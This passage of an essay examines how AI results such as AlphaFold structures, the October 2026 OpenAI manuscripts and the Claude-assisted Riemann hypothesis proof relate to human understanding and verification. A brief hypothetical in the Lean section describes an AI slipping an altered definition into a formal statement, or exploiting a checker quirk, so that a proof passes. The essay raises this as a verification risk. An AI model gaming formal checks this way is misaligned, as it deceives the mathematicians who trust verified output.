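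They can now say what holds sperm and egg together in zebrafish and what happens if a part is missing, which is understanding by Woodward's and Grimm's standard. They didn't need to know why Tmem81 folds as it does. Much as in Duede's examples, they used an opaque prediction as a premise in an explanation that people can understand. In this case, people could also test the idea by experiment, and the explanation was short.

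### Zakharova's trilemma

In drug discovery, as Zakharova describes it, software proposes molecules to fit an AlphaFold structure, and chemists then test the molecules rather than the structure. She asks whether science can be said to know that a protein has a certain shape when the only evidence is AlphaFold's prediction. Three claims seem plausible, and they cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
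2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, that is, something that no human knows or has any way of getting at.

She supports the first by pointing out that scientists treat AlphaFold's structures just as they treat experimental ones, and that astronomers had arguably discovered Neptune before anyone saw it. She supports the second with Halley's comet, which scientists know will return in 2061 because the prediction follows from a known theory. A good record of predictions is not enough for knowledge, just as someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has excellent odds of losing but does not know that they will lose.

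Zakharova keeps both claims and gives up the third. AlphaFold's predictions must then come from a principle of folding inside the network, and this principle must be part of scientific knowledge although no human knows it. She defends this with the philosopher Alexander Bird's account, in which science as a whole is the knower. For Bird, science knows something if it can be stated as a proposition, if procedures tend to filter out falsehoods, and if the result feeds into further research or decisions. No individual has to have it in mind, so a reviewed textbook contains knowledge even while it sits unread in a library.

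But people *can* read the textbook, and Bird calls this kind of access the main way knowledge serves its function in society. Zakharova goes further and thinks that access has mattered only because humans happened to be doing the science, and that the hidden principle serves its function through the predictions it produces.

Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* objects that laboratories could never check more than a small fraction of the 200 million predicted structures. This objection does not seem decisive, because CASP and later comparisons cover a fair sample of ordinary proteins.

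A better objection is that the second claim is too strict. Perhaps an untested prediction can be knowledge if it comes from enough data by a method with good checks on error, even without a known principle behind it. Zakharova replies that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she had assumed from the start. I don't think that answers the objection. Someone who defends reliability as a source of knowledge, as Durán and Formanek do, will say that the question was whether reliability is enough. The lottery is also a poor comparison. Every ticket has the same odds, and the holder has learned nothing about hers in particular, whereas AlphaFold's confidence score depends on the protein and falls when there is little evidence.

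Her own solution also depends on the network containing a principle, which she grants for the sake of argument. She leaves open whether AlphaFold has found the real principle or a set of shortcuts, and the tests above suggest a mixture. Where a prediction comes from a remembered structure, there may be no principle for science to know, and by her second claim the prediction would then not be knowledge.

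If she is right anyway, science can know things that no person knows, and a superintelligence whose findings fed into research and medicine would add to scientific knowledge even if humans understood none of it. But calling the findings knowledge doesn't help a biologist who wants to know why the protein folds and, in this case, has no expert who can explain it.

### What was lost

People who study folding tend not to share Zakharova's view that particular structures are what the protein problem "has always been about". *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* (2022) accepts that prediction may be solved, but says that the question of how a protein reaches its structure is not. *Protein folding – seeing is deceiving* (2021) notes that the most successful prediction methods, including AlphaFold, rely on recognising patterns rather than on a statistical theory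 of folding. *Statistical Evidence for a Helical Nascent Chain* (2021) goes further, holding that identifying the physical forces would answer the problem completely and also allow people to predict structures.

The last claim is too hopeful, because Levinthal's estimate implies that people could know the forces exactly and still be unable to search through the possible shapes. There may also be no short explanation of folding. Zakharova thinks it reasonable to suppose that folding has a general principle, but Winsberg's point about forces that all act at the same scale suggests that it may have only a long and untidy explanation. Either way, AlphaFold did not take an explanation away from biologists, who still understand everything about folding that they understood in 2019.

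AlphaFold may have weakened a practical motive for studying the forces that produce a protein's structure, because anyone who wants the structure can now download it. Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* reviews economic models that raise this worry more generally. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, AI replaces people's effort to learn, and their shared knowledge eventually collapses. In another, by Joshua Gans, researchers gradually shift towards the questions that AI is good at.

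The history of folding research supports this only in part. Outeiral and colleagues recall that early entrants to CASP drew on the physics of folding, and that methods based on known structures soon overtook them. The practical motive for studying the physics had therefore been weakening for many years before AlphaFold. The people who criticized AlphaFold's pathways, second folds and binding sites did so because they still wanted to understand the physics. The Innovation Growth Lab's figure covers new structures, so it cannot show whether fewer people now ask how proteins fold. Counting the researchers and grants devoted to folding mechanisms before and after 2020 would test that directly.

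Disease is the one strong practical reason left to study protein folding. In Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, proteins fail to fold or stay folded as they should, and knowing the correct final structure does not explain what went wrong on the way. Medical researchers still need an answer to Dill's third question, which AlphaFold can't provide. If a system could also predict every misfolding and name a drug to prevent it, people would have little reason to study folding except to understand it.

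## Machine-found proofs and the growing backlog of unexplained results

Biologists can test AlphaFold's predictions in a laboratory, but mathematicians have no such test for most theorems. They have traditionally believed a theorem because somebody had followed its entire proof. In 1976, Appel and Haken asked them to believe the four-colour theorem even though nobody had done so.

Their argument builds on one published in 1879 by Alfred Kempe, a London barrister. If some maps need five colours, one of them must have the fewest countries. Like every flat map, it has a country with five neighbours or fewer. If that country has three neighbours, shrinking it to nothing leaves a smaller map that needs only four colours. When the country goes back in, its neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for it. The original map then needs only four colours, which is a contradiction, so the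 smallest five-colour map can't contain a country with three neighbours. Kempe thought he had similar arguments for countries with four and five neighbours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the one for five.

Appel and Haken replaced the troublesome country with a list of more than 1,000 arrangements of countries, and showed by hand that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that no map containing one of these arrangements could be the smallest. A student can learn the strategy in an afternoon, but nobody has worked through the computer's part.

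The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it and check it. The idea comes from Wittgenstein. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* explains that he required only that people could recognise and reproduce a proof, not that it be short. Tymoczko accepted the theorem, but he pointed out that belief in it rested partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as in an experimental science. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon's proofs become too long for the others to follow, and eventually they accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought computers were better than Simon only because people had good independent reasons to trust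 them.

Paul Teller replied that surveyability matters only because people need some way to check a proof, and that a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had long relied on lengthy hand calculations, which also require trusting that whoever did them made no mistakes. These replies seem right about whether the theorem is true, and later work has strengthened them. In the 1990s four mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a computer could check. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how mathematicians won wider acceptance for such proofs by publishing code that others can run and limiting the computer's work to a few clearly stated steps.

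In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the Fields medalist William Thurston wrote that the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and that it had little to do with doubt. He held that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think more clearly about mathematics, and that the number of theorems they prove is a poor measure of this. Yehuda Rav made a related point in 1999 with an imaginary machine, PYTHIAGORA, which tells mathematicians whether any statement they type in is true. People who had only its answers would lack the methods, constructions and links to other problems that proofs also provide.

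The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples (numbers like 3, 4 and 5) establishes a result with almost no explanation of why it is true. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that any division of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves a triple in at least one group. They used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible divisions to just under a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in about two days. The proof consists almost entirely of these checks. Nobody can say why a division with no triple in either group exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825, or predict what would happen with a slightly different equation without running another search.

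### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

Lean's kernel, a core program small enough for people to read, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from what came before. Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that the checker establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions that the proof uses. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Tymoczko's Martians, for example, could have used Lean to check Simon's proofs.

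They would still have had to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Klowden and Tao cite Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Everyone understands that zero does not count, but an AI that allowed zero could produce a valid formal proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. They add that someone could in theory tamper with a definition in Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that most Lean proofs draw on. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, says it is good practice to run a proof through several kernels, in case it exploits a quirk in one of them.

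This is usually far less work than reading the proof. One of the 2026 results is a 199-page paper about prime numbers, but its formal statement is nine lines long (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

A reader can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A formal proof can show that this holds for n = 1 and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Lean can confirm the algebra with a single command. Someone who draws the numbers as dots learns more. One dot is a square, three more dots along two of its sides make a 2-by-2 square, and five more make a 3-by-3 square. She can then see without adding that 5 + 7 + 9 is a 5-by-5 square with a 2-by-2 corner missing, which is 21. Handling a variant like this is one of the abilities on Hills's list. A Lean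 proof can include the idea behind the drawing, but the kernel also accepts proofs without it.

Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell". A proof with a good smell lets them tell which steps matter most, which are routine and which are new, which also makes them confident that small errors can be repaired. An AI trained only for formal correctness could produce what they call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but yield little insight. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, whom Cutts quotes, goes further and says he would not regard an enormous Lean proof of a famous conjecture as a proof. This is largely a disagreement about the word "proof", since Ellenberg and his critics could agree that such a theorem is true and that nobody can yet explain it.

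People used to learn about a proof by translating it into Lean. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for help checking a theorem of his that he was not quite sure of, and a team led by Johan Commelin finished the job in July 2022. Scholze said during the project that he had learned from the formalisation what made his own argument work, which he had not understood before. Such work has since become much faster. Earlier in 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote that formalising a proof still took five to ten times as long as writing it. By October, Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, described using AI to formalise a classic theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of code. Armstrong gained certainty much sooner than Scholze did, but people do not learn why a theorem works from code they have not read.

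### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the model made progress on 372. Leech and colleagues report that it solved 63 per cent of these completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. The solved problems include 90 from a list of 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

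OpenAI withdrew three of the papers almost at once because of a sign error, the sort of mistake that a formal check catches. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formal proofs in Lean of the main results of 300 of the other 719 papers, about 42 per cent. Another fourteen manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues say is normal for new mathematics. They also noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

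Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 372 results have since been explained. Almost two weeks after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled out one proof because human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. Signal Desk reported that mathematicians would need years to understand the rest.

It matters that these manuscripts have so few readers, partly because they have no author who can explain them. Many papers by human mathematicians also have very few readers, but their authors can usually explain them to anyone who asks. The manuscripts also address problems that mathematicians chose to pose, in some cases decades ago. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many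 new things with them, some of practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but grants that someone might be happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

OpenAI changed its approach when it released three more results on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study each result.

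### Three results that people took in quickly

The proof that Quanta Magazine singled out concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can be from a standard estimate. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie exactly on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows towards nothing. OpenAI's model proved that there are none within an eighth of either edge, which is a form of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The estimate is therefore off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the error is at most around 10⁷⁰. The full hypothesis, which Anthropic's Claude proved in November, lowers that bound to around 10⁴⁰.

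Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at Georgia Tech, told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Many mathematicians had expected such a result to need new concepts. Some of the techniques came from Dunn and from Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who were both among those working to understand the proof. They were very quick by human standards. By comparison, after Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians took about three years to write out full accounts of it.

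The second case is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which came out of work with Anthropic's Fable model in July 2026. The conjecture is about maps that take each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map changes volume, or area in two dimensions, near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the two-dimensional map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) leaves areas unchanged everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that satisfies Keller's condition but that no polynomial map can undo.

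A reader can check the result with a short calculation, by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. But the calculation gives no hint of where the map came from. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that the construction, presented this way, looked like a "massive miracle". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts how he then rebuilt it as an exercise, which he called a "digestion".

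The third case comes from computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once, where each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero, so a better method could only shrink c. One of OpenAI's three results of 26 October was a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. However small c is, this method takes less time than 2^(cn) once n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

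*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recorded that by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof. They gave up the best possible bounds to simplify the argument, and the blog recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand it. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already noticed a consequence for the theory of Turing machines. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a still simpler refutation.

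The result has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. He also read the formal statement in Lean and confirmed that it says what OpenAI intended, though with a slightly weaker bound. Researchers cared about the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) because they had used it to show that many other problems are hard. They wanted to know what had been wrong with it, and a computer check that it was false would not tell them.

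### Tao's five stages

Tao gave a public lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 and published it in August as the essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He asks readers to suppose, without arguing the point, that AI will soon be able to do a good share of research mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems.

If they wanted only solutions, they would get a great many wrong ones. If they wanted only correct solutions, they could end up with a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI. Tao keeps revising the goal in this way until he has a chain of five stages:

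1. Someone, or some system, finds a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. An author writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Referees and other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result takes a settled place in the theory, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

In the past, a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a technique, and then gave talks on it and taught it to students, so the number of solved problems was a passable measure of the other work too. Tao expects this measure to fail when AI produces solutions without the rest. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim for it.

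AI has sped up the early stages far more than the later ones. A proof may take three hours to find and two days to check, but refereeing depends on volunteers who get little credit for it, and a textbook account needs broad agreement that can take decades to form. Unexplained results therefore pile up, a problem Tao calls "proof indigestion". When he wrote the essay, websites such as the Erdős problems database had already received dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert had volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them, and several came from people who said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Speeding up one stage moves the backlog to the next. Lean has since made many proofs easy to verify, for example, but somebody still has to explain them.

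Tao sees signs of the problem that predate modern AI. One example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. Some of the few people who understood it set out to write a unified version, partly so that it would not be lost when they died. Their first volume came out in 1994, and they were still publishing new ones almost thirty years later.

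On the third stage, Tao says that AI-written proofs have nearly perfect grammar and formatting, but often give too much space to trivial points and too little to the new idea, and seldom explain how the result relates to earlier work. He expects AI to get better at this, but he also thinks a text can be too polished. When a person writes a proof, the difficult parts tend to show in an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. He calls this "natural friction", and it shows readers where to slow down. If an AI removes it, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the text becomes easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out.

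Tao became one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, but other students may have given up on the same page. His story shows that a reader can learn from friction, but not that most do. A test called First Proof also suggests that AI can already write acceptable proofs. Experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system's solution needed no more than minor revisions. But a referee's approval does not measure how much a student learns from a proof. The problem Tao describes may also be hard to fix, because the steps that gave an AI trouble need not be the ones that will trouble a person. Readers can rarely find out which steps gave the AI trouble, either. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results.

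Tao concludes that mathematicians should consider a proof incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it. Most of the October manuscripts are still incomplete by that standard.

### What made some proofs easier to digest

Length only partly explains why a proof is hard to understand. Anyone who knew some algebra could check the Jacobian counterexample, but understanding it still took work. Experts made sense of the 199-page quasi-Riemann proof in two weeks. Length is decisive only when a proof is too long for anyone to read, as with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

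Whether readers already have the concepts matters more. Dunn and Radziwiłł could follow the quasi-Riemann proof quickly because part of it was their own work, much as the person waiting in Grimm's example understood the word "traffic". Other mathematicians had the same experience in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He was stunned by how creatively the model had used it, but he didn't have to learn it. This is encouraging about the AI of 2026 but less so about superintelligence. If Carter is right that AI systems working mostly with one another will develop their own concepts, people will lose the advantage that made these proofs quick to read.

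A proof can also be hard to digest because of what it relies on. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The model's proof is only 62 pages, less than a third the length of the quasi-Riemann paper, but Leech and colleagues point out that it depends on two other new results from the same release, so anyone who wants to understand it has to digest three papers.

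In all three quick cases, experts also cared a great deal about the result. The Riemann hypothesis is perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis supported years of other people's work. OpenAI also recruited Impagliazzo, Paturi and their fellow complexity theorist Ryan Williams to study the refutation, although O'Donnell and Kintali worked outside that arrangement and were faster. Separating the effect of the experts' interest from that of their familiarity with the ideas would take more than three famous results, but the other October results could make it possible. All the manuscripts are public, so someone could record each one's length, the techniques it uses, the other new results it needs and the number of people working in its field, then check after a year which ones a mathematician outside OpenAI had explained. Authors could help by saying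 what they understand. About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and a new preprint server called Hexagon asks contributors how much of the text they understand, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

The number of willing experts can also fall. Chuma and colleagues report Tao's observation that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than human ones did, and bring few newcomers into a field. The people who prompted the AI often can't answer questions about the result or give talks on it, and others keep promising directions to themselves for fear that someone with an AI will solve the problem first. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wrote on Tao's blog that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

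Thurston once had the same effect on a field by himself. In the 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published them in a dense style that assumed a lot of background. Within a few years mathematicians were advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning out" the subject. He didn't think he had exhausted it, and concluded that he had mostly given people answers when they wanted to understand foliations. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time on lectures and notes that taught others his way of thinking. He proved fewer theorems than he might have, but the field grew.

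## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the effort to understand it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he could not fully explain. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no paper. By the next day other mathematicians had confirmed that it was correct, but they are still working out why.

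This proof is close to the best case for people who hope to keep up with AI, because number theorists care about this theorem more than any other and have every step of the proof, along with help from the AI that wrote it.

### What the hypothesis says

The zeta function begins as a sum, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. When s is 2, the terms add up to about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p gives the same number, so the sum carries information about the primes. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Casey Dunn (2026) had Claude explain why the sum and product are equal, using interactive pictures. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying the factors for 2 and 3 gives the terms for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and every other number built from 2s and 3s, each exactly once.

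In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which are points on a plane. A point's horizontal position is its real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many points in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its vertical centre line, where the real part is ½. An online database contains more than 103 billion of them, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), and every one is on the line. But no finite list could rule out a zero off the line higher up.

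The effect of the zeros on the primes shows up in a weighted count that the new proof also uses. The count covers every prime power n up to some number y, and each power of a prime p contributes log p × (y/n − 1). The total should be close to y log y − 1.577y + 1.838. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, whose contributions add up to 9.11. The formula gives 9.09.

The small gap comes almost entirely from the zeros. Each adds a ripple whose height grows like y to the power of the zero's real part. If every zero is on the line, the gap is never more than about 0.046√y. When y is a billion, that is less than 1,500 in a total of 19 billion. A zero off the line, with real part 0.6, would add a ripple that grew like y^0.6 and eventually exceeded that limit. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the proof by the mathematician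 Bartosz Naskręcki, includes a plot of the gap for y up to ten million.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Volunteers answered all four in about a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports the results.

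Buzzard first asked whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. To make sure it proved that statement and not a subtly altered one, volunteers put the statement in a separate file and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent programs. A bug in Lean might have let a false proof through, so they also ran the proof on several other checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

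The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker went through the entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Alpöge's files also prove the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern, for example, how evenly the primes are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

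Other mathematicians began to use the theorem at once. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites Alpöge's results by their names in the code. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) limits the density of zeros for a large class of functions related to zeta. Without any hypothesis, its author could prove the limit only where the real part is above 9/10, and the new theorem extends it to real parts above 3/4. Neither argument requires anyone to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that number theorists had been working this way for decades, proving hundreds of results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

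### What people know of the idea

The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an easier theorem related to the hypothesis. That theorem concerns equations such as y² = x³ + 1, where the two sides need only leave the same remainder after division by a prime p. The number of solutions, counted as pairs (x, y) of remainders, differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 7, there are 11 solutions, a difference of 4, and the theorem allows a difference of up to about 5.3.

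Stepanov's trick was to construct a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it is zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. But repeated zeros count more than once toward that total. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, which counts as two. If the polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions, and a higher multiplicity would lower the limit further.

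Mathematicians check whether a zero of a polynomial is repeated by differentiating, because at a double zero both the polynomial and its derivative, or rate of change, are zero. The method fails for ordinary primes because a whole number such as 7 is a constant and has no useful rate of change. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that multiplicity over the integers would correspond to "something like differentiating whole numbers".

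The new proof imitates multiplicity with theta lifts. A sine wave looks the same when shifted by one full period, and an automorphic form is a function with a much richer family of such symmetries. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one family of symmetries into one with another. In the proof, each lift stands in for one more repetition of a zero. A few lifts would not be enough, and Claude suggested a chain whose length is about the square root of the range of primes in question. For primes up to a million, that means about a thousand lifts. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits this decisive idea to Claude. Alpöge had supplied the simpler problem that suggested it, in which two quite different ideas worked together.

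Naskręcki divides the argument into three parts. The first uses the chain of lifts to put an upper limit on combinations of weighted prime counts like the one above. The limit is slightly higher than √y and holds throughout certain very long stretches, such as from a million to a billion. The second part uses standard analysis to show that a zero to the right of the line would push these combinations above the limit. Roughly, the zero's ripple rises as well as falls, and the stretches are long enough that it would have to rise too high somewhere. The third part uses a symmetry that Riemann knew. Any zero to the left of the line has a mirror image to the right, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out on the left.

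A graduate student could learn the second and third parts. Almost all the difficulty is in the first part, which combines theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, each a separate specialism. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

Alpöge's own description has not helped much. An expert told Quanta Magazine that his note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

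### Sixteen years of reading

The code is 17 million lines long. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, a person would take about 16 years to finish it. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks it is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. The code also had almost no comments explaining what any of it was for.

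Alpöge wrote in his note that he had amused himself by producing a version in ordinary prose, which passed 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. It is a poor guide to the length of the argument. He did not publish the draft, so nobody else can count its pages, and by his account its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½. The number of lines of Lean is a better measure because anyone can count them.

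Even the line count makes the proof look stranger than it is. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that a volunteer project found the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs. Much of this is established mathematics that nobody had yet formalised in Lean, and a specialist would already know a good part of it.

The volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems never used. They could remove only about 8 per cent, and what was left would not compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions. The edition with documentation for human readers has about 300,000 lines of code, and the other, which they made as short as they could, has about 76,000.

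At the earlier pace, the 300,000-line edition would take 104 days to read, which a determined doctoral student could manage. The 76,000-line edition would take 26 days, though it was written to be short rather than clear. Jay estimates that the short edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but this assumes that the original needs 250,000 pages. A draft that spells out such obvious points is probably far longer than necessary.

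Boolos's inference became short once somebody thought of the right set. It is too early to say whether a similar idea has shortened this proof. Most of the reduction so far may come from removing repetition, which makes a proof quicker to read but doesn't simplify its idea. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, and he suspected that he had made many poor choices in it.

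### Twelve days of explanation

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page guide to the proof online on 21 November, one day after the release. By the next day it had grown to 265 pages. On his page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes the guide as a working draft that he wrote with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to help people study the proof. He restricts the argument to the zeta function, puts as much of it as he can into classical language, and works through the simplest case in full.

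Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling on the weighted prime count, which he calls the main inequality. He reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. The Lean code proves everything the theorem needs, so the theorem is not in doubt, but a reader who finishes all 265 pages still has to rely on the machine for the thirteen hypotheses.

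Naskręcki had also begun his map by the end of the first day. It links each of fourteen components to the lines of Lean that carry it out, so a reader who doubts a sentence can look up the code behind it. On 22 November, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Two days later *The Register* quoted Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

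The shortened code was a better starting point for the explainers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what they had produced by 30 November. Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of Sernau's version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which states exactly which steps a reader must still take on trust. The company Axiom had extended the method to the corresponding hypothesis for families of larger number systems, although its result depends on three published theorems that it has not yet formalised.

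The extension shows that a person or system can already adapt the argument to a new case, which Hills lists as a sign of understanding. But Axiom develops AI for mathematics, and AI can adapt a proof in Lean, so the extension is weak evidence about what any person understands.

The latest account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), appeared on 2 December. It builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein and gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a weaker starting point. Holtz counts only inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. If that system includes the square root of −1, for example, 3 is inert but 5 is not, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). She needs to control the count only on average, and only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). This is digestion in Tao's sense, because it shows that the original proof established more than it had to.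 But Holtz does not derive the essential arithmetic bound.

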